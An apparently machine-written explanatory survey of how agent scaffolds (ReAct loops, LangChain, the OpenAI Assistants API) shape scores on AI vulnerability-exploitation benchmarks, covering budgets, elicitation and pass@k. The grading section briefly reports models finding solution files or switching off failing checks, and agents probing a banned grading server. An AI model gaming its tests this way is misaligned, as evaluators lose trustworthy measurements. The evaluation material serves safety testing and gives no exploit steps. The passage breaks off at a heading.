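# Agent scaffolds for vulnerability exploitation: ReAct, LangChain, the OpenAI Assistants API and their effect on measured capability

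## Models, scaffolds and exploitation tests

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a web page, run a program or see the results. A scaffold, which some authors call a harness, is the software around the model that makes these things possible. It sends the model prompts, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and returns the results. A model together with its scaffold and tools is an agent. Since 2024 researchers have been testing whether agents can exploit flaws in real software without human help, and governments use such tests when they judge how risky a model is.

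A benchmark score measures the whole agent, so one model can get very different scores on the same tasks when only the software around it changes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a clear recent example. It reports results for OpenAI's September 2026 model under two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The Standard scaffold is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. (ARC Prize's summary compares 62.7% with 99.9%, which mixes the two settings.)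 At maximum effort, the higher-scoring run cost about $17,300 and the lower-scoring one about $26,100, so extra spending does not explain the gap.

The same results suggest that such a score can't, in general, be divided into points for the model and points for the scaffold. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points under the Standard scaffold and less than one under the Provider Adapter. Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, because a score of 98% has little room to rise. Still, the effect of a change to the model depends on the scaffold, and presumably vice versa.

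### The parts of a scaffold

Suppose someone wants to know which of 200 text files contains the word "invoice" most often. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt that states the task and lists the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request, in this case to run a command that counts the word in every file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. If the command fails, the scaffold also sends back the error message, and the model can correct the command. This loop continues until the model gives an answer or a stopping rule, such as a limit of 20 steps, ends the run.

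That covers four of the usual parts (prompt, loop, tools and stopping rule), and none of them has to be elaborate. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) needed only 91 lines of code for the agent with which GPT-4 exploited known flaws in a laboratory. Other scaffolds are much larger. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds for programming work and found that the number of tools the model could call ranged from 0 to 37. Yet every scaffold that let the model act by itself gave it some way to read, search, edit and run code.

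The remaining part is memory. A model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the scaffold must resend the history each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the twentieth request contains 20,000 tokens, and the model has processed 210,000 in total. Eventually the history exceeds the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, and the scaffold must drop or shorten some of it. Rombaut counted seven strategies for doing so among the 13 scaffolds.

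The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The benchmark's own scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move, eventually without the earliest messages. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra point the same way.

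### Budget and elicitation

A budget is the limit on the steps, tokens, time or money that an agent may spend on a task, and it can decide the result of a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on its own set of narrow cybersecurity tasks with increasing token limits. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at one million would have recorded all of them as failures. AISI recommends reporting a curve of score against budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the last point is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

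Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, scaffold and budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score a better set-up would have produced. This gap can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, because the best possible set-up is unknown. Researchers can only establish a minimum by finding a set-up that scores higher.

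ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about how hard an evaluator should try to get the best performance from a model. ARC Prize keeps its plain scaffold because a shared interface lets it compare companies' models fairly, and because it thinks a truly general system should manage with it. OpenAI prefers tests that use the settings of its commercial products, because that is how people use the model. Both positions seem reasonable to me as answers to different questions, and the official guidance roughly agrees. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always hold the scoring rules constant across models, but let the purpose of the test decide whether the prompts and settings stay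 constant too. Someone who wants to know the most that a model could do has good reason to adapt the prompts and settings to it.

Elicitation can also push a score too high. An evaluator who repeatedly adjusts a prompt on the same tasks used for the final result may end up with a prompt that works only on those tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping the remaining 20–30% untouched until the final run.

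### Vulnerabilities, exploits and CVEs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software ought to prevent. For example, a plug-in for a school's website might delete course records on request without checking that the request comes from an administrator. An exploit is the action or series of actions that uses the flaw to produce an effect, such as deleting the records. Someone who knows about a flaw may still not know how to exploit it. Fang and colleagues point out that many public descriptions do not include the steps, so an attacker has to work them out.

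Those descriptions come from a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each entry, or CVE, has a number, such as CVE-2024-4223, and a short description of the flaw and the product versions it affects. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the entries with severity scores out of 10.

Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker first, so that it can release a fix, called a patch. The catalogue entry often comes out after that. Many organisations do not install the patch right away, and until they do, anyone can read the description and look for systems that still have the flaw. Security specialists call a flaw in this state a one-day vulnerability. A zero-day vulnerability is one that defenders do not yet know about.

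Evaluators use the terms "one-day" and "zero-day" a little differently from their usual sense. In the one-day setting, the agent receives the public description of the vulnerability. In the zero-day setting, it must find the vulnerability without a description. The flaw is usually the same in both settings and has been public for some time, so the zero-day setting only imitates a real zero-day. The model's training text may have included the vulnerability's catalogue entry, so testers compare the vulnerability's date with the model's knowledge cutoff. Of the 15 vulnerabilities that Fang and colleagues used, 11 were past the knowledge cutoff of their GPT-4 model.

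### How an exploitation test works

An exploitation test needs an isolated copy of the vulnerable software, a stated goal, a grader, a budget and repeated attempts. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), for example, is a test of this kind built from 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications.

The researchers installed each application in containers, isolated environments that behave like small separate computers, so that the agent could attack it without touching anyone's real website. They also exploited every flaw themselves first, which took between 5 and 24 hours each. Without proof that a task can be solved, a score of zero is hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, when a leading model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

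The agent then gets the application's address and a goal. Zhu and colleagues defined eight goals, including making the site stop responding and logging in as its administrator, and achieving any one of them counts as success. This makes grading practical, but an agent may reach a goal through an easier flaw than the one the testers had in mind, and an attack that achieves none of the eight goals scores nothing.

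The grader is the program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Fang and colleagues judged attempts by hand, while Zhu and colleagues wrote a program for each application that checks its state, such as whether a database's contents have changed. Checking the state is safer than trusting the agent's own account. Anthropic gives the example of a travel agent that announces a booked flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A grading program can still pass an attempt that should fail. NAAIMES mentions models that found solution files left in the test environment or switched off the checks they were failing. Zhu and colleagues banned attacks on their grading server, but some agents still wasted steps studying it.

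CVE-Bench allowed 30 rounds of the loop per attempt and ran each experiment five times. Repetition is necessary because a model's output varies between runs. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's word choice, and NAAIMES notes that some variation remains even when evaluators set it to zero.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that an agent solves a task in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that it solves the task at least once in k attempts. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence:

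pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 40% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. Comparing one agent's pass@5 with another's pass@1 is therefore a poor way to judge which is better. The 2024 GPT-4 agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, and its better-known score of 87% is pass@5.

The formula applies to one task at a time. If an agent on a test with two tasks solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second, its average success rate is 40%, but its pass@5 across the test is only about 50%, because retries don't help with the second task. Putting the average into the formula would give 92%.

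In practice evaluators do not know p. They run the agent n times on a task, with n at least as large as k, and count c successes. The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If there are fewer than k failures, no choice contains only failures, and the estimate is 1. For example, if an agent tries five times to repair a spreadsheet formula and succeeds twice, three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Putting c/n = 0.4 into the first formula would give 0.64, but this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

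When n equals k, as when someone runs each task five times and reports pass@5, the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1. On a benchmark with a dozen or so tasks, one lucky run can raise the overall score by several percentage points.

Pass@k suits cases in which a single success is enough. For a product that has to work every time, Anthropic suggests the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is about 42% over three attempts for an agent with a 75% success rate. As AISI points out, an evaluator can use the same number of tokens on several short attempts or on one long attempt in which the agent has time to notice its mistakes, and the two may not give the same score.

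### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of study bear on how much of a score is due to the scaffold. Demonstrations, such as the 2024 work with GPT-4, establish that one combination of model and scaffold can exploit certain flaws, but they don't show how much each contributes. Comparisons on security benchmarks can partly show this by running the same model in several scaffolds against the same vulnerabilities. Other researchers keep the model fixed and improve its scaffold, and the elicitation gap of the earlier test is at least as large as their gains. Comparisons on general tasks have little to do with hacking but can cover more models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), for example, tests five models in each of three scaffolds on questions for general-purpose assistants, which can reveal whether a scaffold that helps one model also helps another. Tests on whole networks and against human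 professionals show whether success on single flaws carries over to longer work, and how agents compare with those professionals. Audits of benchmarks and published scores can reveal that a task had no solution, that a grader accepted wrong answers, or that two scores were not comparable.

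## The ReAct loop

The most common design for the loop at the centre of a scaffold is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined prompting a language model to reason with prompting it to act, which researchers had mostly studied separately.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Everything it writes comes from its training, so it can't check a fact it has recalled wrongly, and later steps build on the mistake. In acting-only prompting, the model issues actions, such as search queries or moves in a game, with no written reasoning between them. An acting-only agent gets new information but often fails to use it. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, an agent playing a text game set in a house looks for a pepper shaker at a sink that doesn't contain one, then keeps issuing commands as if it did.

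ReAct alternates reasoning and acting, so that the reasoning guides the next action and the action's result can correct the reasoning. At step t, an ordinary agent's context contains every observation and action so far, c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_t), where each action comes from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible text. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It only becomes part of the context for the next step.

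### The loop step by step

In the pseudocode below, h is the history that the scaffold sends to the model on each turn.

```
h = instructions + tool list + task
repeat up to max_turns times:
    thought, action = model(h)
    if action is finish(answer):
        return answer
    observation = run(action)
    h = h + thought + action + observation
return "no answer"
```

The model handles only the third line of the loop, and the scaffold handles the rest. The loop stops when the model calls "finish" or the turns run out. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps for answering questions and five for checking facts, because they found that more steps did not help.

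Suppose three servers each keep a log file, and someone wants to know which file records the most failed backups. A run might go like this:

| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed backups should contain the word "failed". | Count the lines with "failed" in each file and show the first match | server-a: 31, "login failed"; server-b: 12, "backup failed"; server-c: 9, "backup failed" |
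| 2 | The count for server-a includes failed logins, so the search was too broad. | Count the lines with "backup failed" in each file | server-a: 5; server-b: 12; server-c: 9 |
| 3 | server-b has the most. | finish(server-b) | None; the run ends |

If the model had answered after the first turn, it would have named the wrong server. It could notice the mistake only because the output included a matching line as well as the count. Small decisions about what a tool prints can therefore change a score even when the model and the loop stay the same.

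### Why cost grows faster than the number of turns

The scaffold resends the whole history on every turn, so each turn costs more than the one before. Let F be the number of tokens in the initial prompt, d the number added per turn and R the number of turns. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) gives the total input as:

total = R × F + d × R(R − 1)/2

An agent that starts with a 1,000-token prompt, adds 2,000 tokens per turn and resends the full history each time will send 20,000 + 380,000 = 400,000 input tokens over 20 turns, compared with 100,000 over 10. The first request contains 1,000 tokens and the twentieth contains 39,000. If an evaluator counts every input token, doubling this agent's limit from 400,000 to 800,000 increases the number of turns only from 20 to 28.

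Prompt caching lowers the price of the repeated text. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored computation and charge less for that part, often about a tenth of the normal rate. In the example, 361,000 of the 400,000 tokens are repeats. If those are charged at a tenth of the normal rate, the whole input costs as much as about 75,000 uncached tokens. Going from 20 turns to 40 would still roughly triple that cost. Cached tokens take up as much of the context window as any others.

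Real runs behave similarly. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, recalculated the cost of 600 published runs by programming agents, assuming near-perfect caching. About 98.6% of the input tokens were repeats, and ignoring the discount for cached tokens overstated the cost about sevenfold. If caching worked only 75% as well, the overstatement fell to 2.4 times. Cost rose roughly with the number of turns to the power 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. A dollar figure for an agent's run means little unless the evaluator says how they priced cached tokens.

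Alternatively, the scaffold can send less by holding every request to a fixed size W. The total then can't exceed R × W (*Agentic Context Management*, 2026), and cost grows in proportion to the number of turns. Truncation keeps requests within this size by deleting old messages or cutting long tool outputs. Summarising, or compaction, has a model replace part of the history with a shorter text.

Either method can remove something the agent needs. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion in 9,400 runs on software-repair tasks, with two agents that used the same model. When the last two turns stayed intact, 37 of 42 comparisons showed no significant drop in tasks solved, but the agents often fetched the deleted material again. One of them, Trae Agent, solved 70 of 100 tasks without tool output older than two turns, compared with an average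 of 74.6 when it kept everything. Deletion made its typical run 73% longer, and 29 runs reached the 200-turn limit. A tighter limit would probably have increased the loss in tasks solved.

Deletion also saved no money once Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues counted the cache discount. At a flat price per token, it was cheaper than keeping the full history in 26 of the 42 comparisons. With the discount, it was cheaper in none, because changing an old message means that all the text after it is no longer cached and is billed at full price. They did not test summaries. Kumar compared simple truncation with having a cheaper model summarize long tool outputs and found almost no difference in cost. The case for summaries therefore depends on whether they preserve useful information better, which he did not measure.

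Kumar also found that when a scaffold cut an output short and its notice suggested how to narrow the request, the agent did so in its next action 77% of the time, compared with 44% when the notice made no suggestion. The agents weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of notice, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments on PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without training it further. The prompt for each task contained a few examples of people solving similar problems, with their thoughts written in. The researchers deleted the thoughts from these examples to build the acting-only baseline, and deleted the actions and observations to build the reasoning-only baseline.

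The ReAct paper used four tests. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player finds and moves household objects, sometimes across more than 50 locations. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent must buy one that fits a customer's description. All scores below are percentages.

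| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Reasoning only, majority of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |
| Systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

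ReAct scored higher than acting alone on all four tests, but on HotpotQA it scored below both reasoning alone and a direct answer with no reasoning or tools. To find out why, the researchers read 200 HotpotQA runs, half from ReAct and half from reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of those with ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and unhelpful search results caused another 23%.

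Those results depended partly on the search tool, which Yao and colleagues deliberately made weak. It returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page if the model named the page exactly, or the next sentence containing a given phrase. The HotpotQA score therefore reflects both ReAct and a poor search engine, and a better engine might have reversed the result. ReAct and reasoning alone also made different mistakes, so combining them helped. The best HotpotQA score came from running ReAct first and, if it found no answer within seven steps, taking the majority vote of 21 reasoning-only answers.

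ReAct's advantage was much larger in the game and the shop, where the agent has to keep track of a changing situation. In ALFWorld it beat BUTLER, a system trained on about 100,000 expert games for each type of task. The 71% is the score of the best of six prompts tried per task type, which differed only in which two of three worked examples they contained and in what order. The average was 57% and the worst was 48%, so the choice and order of examples moved the score by as much as 23 points with the same model, tools and loop. The acting-only and BUTLER scores are also the best of several tries, so the comparison is reasonably fair, and ReAct's worst prompt still beat both. However, 57% is a better estimate than 71% of what one untested prompt would achieve.

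Yao and colleagues attributed the gain to what the thoughts contained. When they restricted the thoughts to describing the surroundings and the immediate goal, the best score in the game fell from 71% to 53%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation. In its experiments on ALFWorld and similar tasks, performance depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on the alternation of thoughts and actions or the specific content of the thoughts. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. This fits the variation in scores between Yao and colleagues' own prompts. The finding weakens the claim that interleaved thoughts caused the improvement, but not the case for letting a model see the results of its actions, since an agent can't know what is in a drawer without opening it.

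The benefit also varied with the model and its training. According to *ReAct Prompting*, the project's code page, GPT-3 did better than PaLM-540B in the game (78.4% against 70.9%) but worse in the shop (35.8% against 40%). Smaller models struggled to learn the format from examples. On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods for two versions of PaLM, about a ninth and a seventieth the size of PaLM-540B. Further training on 3,000 successful ReAct runs made ReAct the best of the four, and the smaller model then outperformed every prompting method on the larger one, which was nearly eight times its size.

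### Other ways to organise the work

*ReWOO* (2023) uses a plan-then-execute scaffold, which separates decisions from actions. A planner writes out all the tool calls before any of them runs, workers carry them out, and a solver reads the results and writes the answer. The model doesn't have to reread a growing history after every result, but it also can't change the plan when a result is unexpected. In the log example, the scaffold would have reported server-a if the planner had chosen to count "failed".

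*ReWOO* nevertheless reports higher accuracy than ReAct, and its analysis of failed runs suggests why. When one tool failed, ReAct tended to try another, return to the first and continue until it ran out of context. It hit GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens in 18 of the failures, while the planner-based design never did. But *ReWOO* also reports 11 cases in which its own design reasoned soundly and got good tool results but still missed the answer, against three for ReAct. The planner-based design's advantage in avoiding the token limit has probably shrunk, because current context windows are far larger; Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues ran their agents with a window of about 262,000 tokens.

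Some plan-then-execute designs are less rigid. In the version from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then works through it with tools in a fresh conversation. The second conversation is itself a loop, so the model can depart from the plan. Another design, LLMCompiler, identifies which tool calls depend on one another and runs the independent ones at the same time. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning is wasteful when the workflow is predictable and new results change only the details. Converting a folder of files fits that description, but finding the cause of an unfamiliar error usually doesn't, because each result determines what to try next.

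An advisor design adds deliberation before each action. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses one called Triframe. One model call suggests a strategy, several parallel calls propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. This lets the agent reject a bad idea before acting on it, but it requires many model calls per step. The GAIA study's Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold is similar but reviews the work after the agent has acted. A planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts with tools, and a rater decides whether the work needs revision.

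In a multi-agent design, a main agent hands parts of the task to subagents that have their own histories. *Deep Agent*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect evaluation software, has subagents for research, planning and general work. Each starts with only a description of its assignment and returns only a summary of its work to the main agent. If a subagent reads 30,000 tokens of documentation and returns 300, the main agent resends 300 tokens on later turns instead of 30,000. The main agent's decisions then depend on whether the summary kept the important details. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a stricter version in which the main agent doesn't replay its own history either. Each turn begins with a new prompt containing the question, the initial plan and a short record of completed actions.

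Scaffolds often combine several kinds of loop, so the name of the main one doesn't fully describe what the agent does. Of the 13 programming scaffolds that Rombaut examined, seven used a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure, but 11 combined more than one kind. Besides ReAct and plan-then-execute, he found loops that write code, test it and repair it, loops that restart failed attempts, and tree searches that explore several possible continuations.

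### Native tool calls and reasoning models

In 2022 the model learned the format of an action from the examples in its prompt. It wrote actions such as "search[Paris]" as ordinary text, and the scaffold had to recognise them and extract the search term. Developers now train models to produce structured tool calls (native tool calling), so the prompt no longer needs worked examples. The 2024 criticism of ReAct's examples is therefore less relevant to current agents, but just as relevant to interpreting the original results.

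Reasoning models changed the thought step of the loop, because they generate reasoning before a tool call without being shown examples. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The model's response can contain a reasoning item and a tool call, and the scaffold adds both to the history along with the tool's result. The cycle is still thought, action and observation, but the full reasoning is encrypted. The scaffold can return it to the model, but a person can read only a summary.

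This removes one of the benefits that Yao and colleagues claimed for ReAct. They could read every thought, and in one game they turned a failing run into a successful one by editing a claim the agent had made up in its reasoning. An evaluator who sees only a summary can't do that, and may find it harder to tell whether a run failed because the agent lacked the ability or because it misunderstood the task.

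Scaffold designers also have to decide whether to keep an agent's old reasoning, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that deleting reasoning more than two turns old caused no significant loss in tasks solved. Even when they deleted all of it immediately, both agents solved about as many tasks, although one took about twice as many turns. OpenAI, by contrast, nearly tripled a model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by keeping its reasoning and summarising its history at the same time, so the gain can't be credited to the reasoning alone. The difference may also come from the tasks, since a programming agent can reread the code it has changed, while an agent's guesses about the rules of an unfamiliar game may exist only in its reasoning.

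The stopping rule also changed. Codex ends its loop when the model replies without a tool call. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for Inspect's version of the loop, models sometimes write that they will call a tool but then don't call it, which would end the run by accident under that rule. Inspect therefore has the model call a "submit" tool when it finishes, and prompts it to continue if it stops calling tools before then.

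### Why the plain loop is still a baseline

UK AISI recommends using a ReAct agent as the baseline for more complex agents, and its developers report that it is surprisingly hard to tune a more complex agent to do better across varied tasks. They warn that an agent using the plain loop can lose track of long tasks, so they built a version with subagents, but they saw no difference between the two on some shorter, difficult benchmarks. METR likewise found no significant gain from two commercial programming scaffolds over its own general ones. The loop is easy to build, works with almost any model and has few parts that might favour one company's products. *ReAct Prompting* directs readers to a ready-made version in LangChain, a software library for building agents.

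Simple loops may hold up partly because of how models are trained. A model that already plans and checks its work has less need for a scaffold that prompts it to. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found large gaps between loop designs, but it tested models with their reasoning mode switched off, so its results don't rule out this explanation.

Even a plain ReAct baseline has settings that affect its score. By default, Inspect ends a run when the history fills the context window, so an agent can fail a long task because it runs out of context. An evaluator can instead have Inspect delete about 30% of the conversation and continue, or turn on compaction, which UK AISI sets to begin when the window is 90% full. The evaluator can also allow several submissions, so that the agent can keep working after a wrong one. Three such submissions differ from pass@3 because the agent keeps its history and learns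 that its earlier answers were wrong.

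## LangChain and the OpenAI Assistants API

Before the 2024 agent that exploited known flaws, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 isolated websites without telling it what was wrong with them. Both agents used LangChain and OpenAI's Assistants API. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) LangChain, an open-source library, called OpenAI's service and executed the functions that the model requested. The Assistants API, an online service, stored the conversation and offered built-in tools, such as a sandbox for running Python. The researchers added a prompt, a browser, a terminal and, for the website agent, six public documents on web hacking. Because they used ready-made software, the website agent took only 85 lines of code.

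Both studies ran the eight open-source models without the Assistants API, using LangChain to access them through Together AI, a hosting company. Comparing these models with GPT-4 therefore also meant comparing two scaffolds. GPT-3.5 did have the Assistants API, but it solved only one website task and exploited none of the known flaws, so the API alone can't account for GPT-4's lead.

### LangChain's agent executor

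In 2023–24, LangChain agents had two parts. The model, prompt and output parser together chose the next step, and the agent executor ran the chosen tools and kept the loop going.

A tool was a function with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The model received these but not the function's code, so a vague description could lead it to misuse a working tool.

The output parser turned the model's text into something the executor could act on. To call a tool, LangChain's *ReActSingleInputOutputParser* required a line starting with "Action:" followed by the tool's name, then a line starting with "Action Input:" followed by the input, such as "what is the temperature in SF". A line starting with "Final Answer:" ended the run.

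A reply in any other form caused a parsing error, and by default that error stopped the agent. LangChain's *Handle parsing errors* describes a setting that instead sent the error back to the model for another try, with either a generic message or one written by the developer. This setting can greatly affect a score. A model that formats 97% of its replies correctly will complete 20 turns without a formatting mistake only about 54% of the time. Under the default setting, the other 46% of runs would crash, regardless of the model's ability to do the task. Fang and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 and the open-source models seemed much worse at using tools than GPT-4. Some of the open-source models' failures may therefore have been formatting failures, but the scores alone don't separate these from other failures.

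A missing label could make the whole run fail, but a misspelt tool name used up only one turn. If the model called a tool that did not exist, LangChain's executor returned the names of the available tools and the run continued.

By default, LangChain's agent executor allowed 15 iterations and set no time limit. The iteration limit would have been too low for much of the 2024 work. When given the public description of a vulnerability, the GPT-4 agent averaged more than 15 actions per run on 10 of the 15 vulnerabilities, and one successful run took 100 steps. Fang and colleagues must have raised the limit or used a different loop, unless the model often requested several tools at once, which the executor counted as one iteration. Someone who reran their tests with the default might have recorded many failures caused by the limit rather than the model.

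When a run reached the limit, the executor returned a fixed message that the agent had stopped. Developers could instead set it to call the model once more for a final answer. The extra call makes little difference when a grader checks whether a database has changed, but on a test of factual questions it could produce a correct answer where there would otherwise be none. The ordinary executor checked the time limit only between iterations, so a slow tool could overrun it, while the asynchronous version stopped the tool when time ran out.

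### What replaced the executor

LangChain's developers found the executor too limited for more sophisticated agents and began phasing it out in favour of their newer library, LangGraph, which had its own ready-made ReAct agent, `create_react_agent`. With version 1.0 of the main library, LangChain deprecated that agent too and introduced `create_agent`, which runs on LangGraph.

Developers adjust the new agent with middleware, code that runs before or after each model call or around a tool call. Its uses, according to LangChain's migration guide, include summarising the history, trimming messages and handling tool errors. These choices affect scores, as the old defaults did, so an evaluator who reports only "a LangChain agent" leaves out much of the set-up.

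The old executor is still available in the separate `langchain-classic` package, and LangChain's *AgentExecutor* page documents its settings. But LangChain warns that its original text-based ReAct agent is old and not well suited to production.

Many developers of programming agents don't use libraries such as LangChain. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined about four million lines of source code from eleven coding scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None ran on LangChain, LangGraph or another general agent library. Their developers had written their own loops, in one case within a scaffold of about 100 lines. Eleven coding tools can't represent every agent, but they give some reason to doubt that LangChain's old defaults resemble the scaffolds in which people now use these models.

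### Assistants, threads, runs and run steps

OpenAI's older Chat Completions API kept no record between requests. As OpenAI's *Assistants API Overview (Python SDK)* explains, the developer had to manage the conversation, the tool definitions, any reference documents and the execution of code. The Assistants API took over much of this work with four kinds of stored object:

- An assistant held the choice of model, the instructions and up to 128 tools.
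- A thread held the messages of one conversation, up to 100,000 of them.
- A run was one execution of an assistant on a thread.
- A run step recorded one thing that happened during a run, either a new message or a set of tool calls.

OpenAI ran the built-in tools, which were the code sandbox and a search over uploaded files. The developer's own software had to run all the others, and in the 2024 agents LangChain did this.

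LangChain's *OpenAI assistants* shows how the layers worked together on a harmless request. The developer creates an assistant, instructs it to act as a maths tutor, and gives it an outside tool that runs Python. A user then asks it to calculate 10 − 4^2.7.

| Status of the run | What happens |
|---|---|
| Queued | LangChain sends the question, and OpenAI creates a thread and a run |
| In progress | The model reads the question and generates a tool call containing a line of Python |
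| Requires action | LangChain runs the code in the outside sandbox and submits the output, −32.22425314473263 |
| Queued, then in progress | The model reads the output and writes an answer |
| Completed | LangChain fetches the answer, "approximately −32.224" |

LangChain's code checks the run's status with OpenAI once a second. It labels the tool's output with the call, run and thread IDs so that OpenAI can match the output to the call. If the assistant had used OpenAI's own code sandbox, the run would never have paused for LangChain to run a tool. The whole loop would have taken place on OpenAI's servers, and LangChain would only have sent a question and received an answer.

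The user next writes "now add 17.241". LangChain sends only those words and the thread's identifier, but the model's new code contains the entire calculation, 10 − 4^2.7 + 17.241, because OpenAI had stored the first question and included it in the model's input.

### What "persistent" meant

This storage is what OpenAI meant by persistent threads. In its launch message, which a developer quotes in the discussion under OpenAI (2025)'s shutdown notice, OpenAI invited developers to "hand off thread state management to OpenAI" and so work around the limits of the context window. OpenAI's servers, not the developer's scaffold, re-sent the history and selected what to leave out when it grew too long.

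OpenAI gave at least three descriptions of how the Assistants API truncated long threads. In a forum discussion, *Does threads only truncate previous messages*, a member of the Assistants team wrote that the service stopped showing the model older messages that no longer fitted. According to the API reference, as a developer quotes it in *Assistant API v2*, the service cut messages from the middle of the thread. OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive* says that the service tried to truncate "smartly" before dropping the messages it treated as least important.

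The differences may exist because the rule changed over time, but they still matter to an experimenter. Removing the oldest messages could remove the task itself. Removing the middle ones would keep the task and the latest results but lose what the agent had already tried, so the agent might repeat failed attempts and its evaluator might attribute this to poor planning.

The stored thread did not show which of these had happened. The team member said that the service kept the hidden messages and only stopped showing them to the model. An experimenter who downloaded the thread afterwards would therefore see the complete conversation, even if the model had read only part of it. Threads also stored only messages, so a full record required the run steps, which listed the tool calls.

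The Assistants API let developers limit the history to a chosen number of recent messages or cap the tokens used in a run. The input cap covered all the model calls in a run together. In OpenAI's example, a run has a cap of 500 input tokens, so if the first call uses 200, the second can use only 300. With this cap, an agent therefore had fewer input tokens left as its history grew.

### How interface limits enter a score

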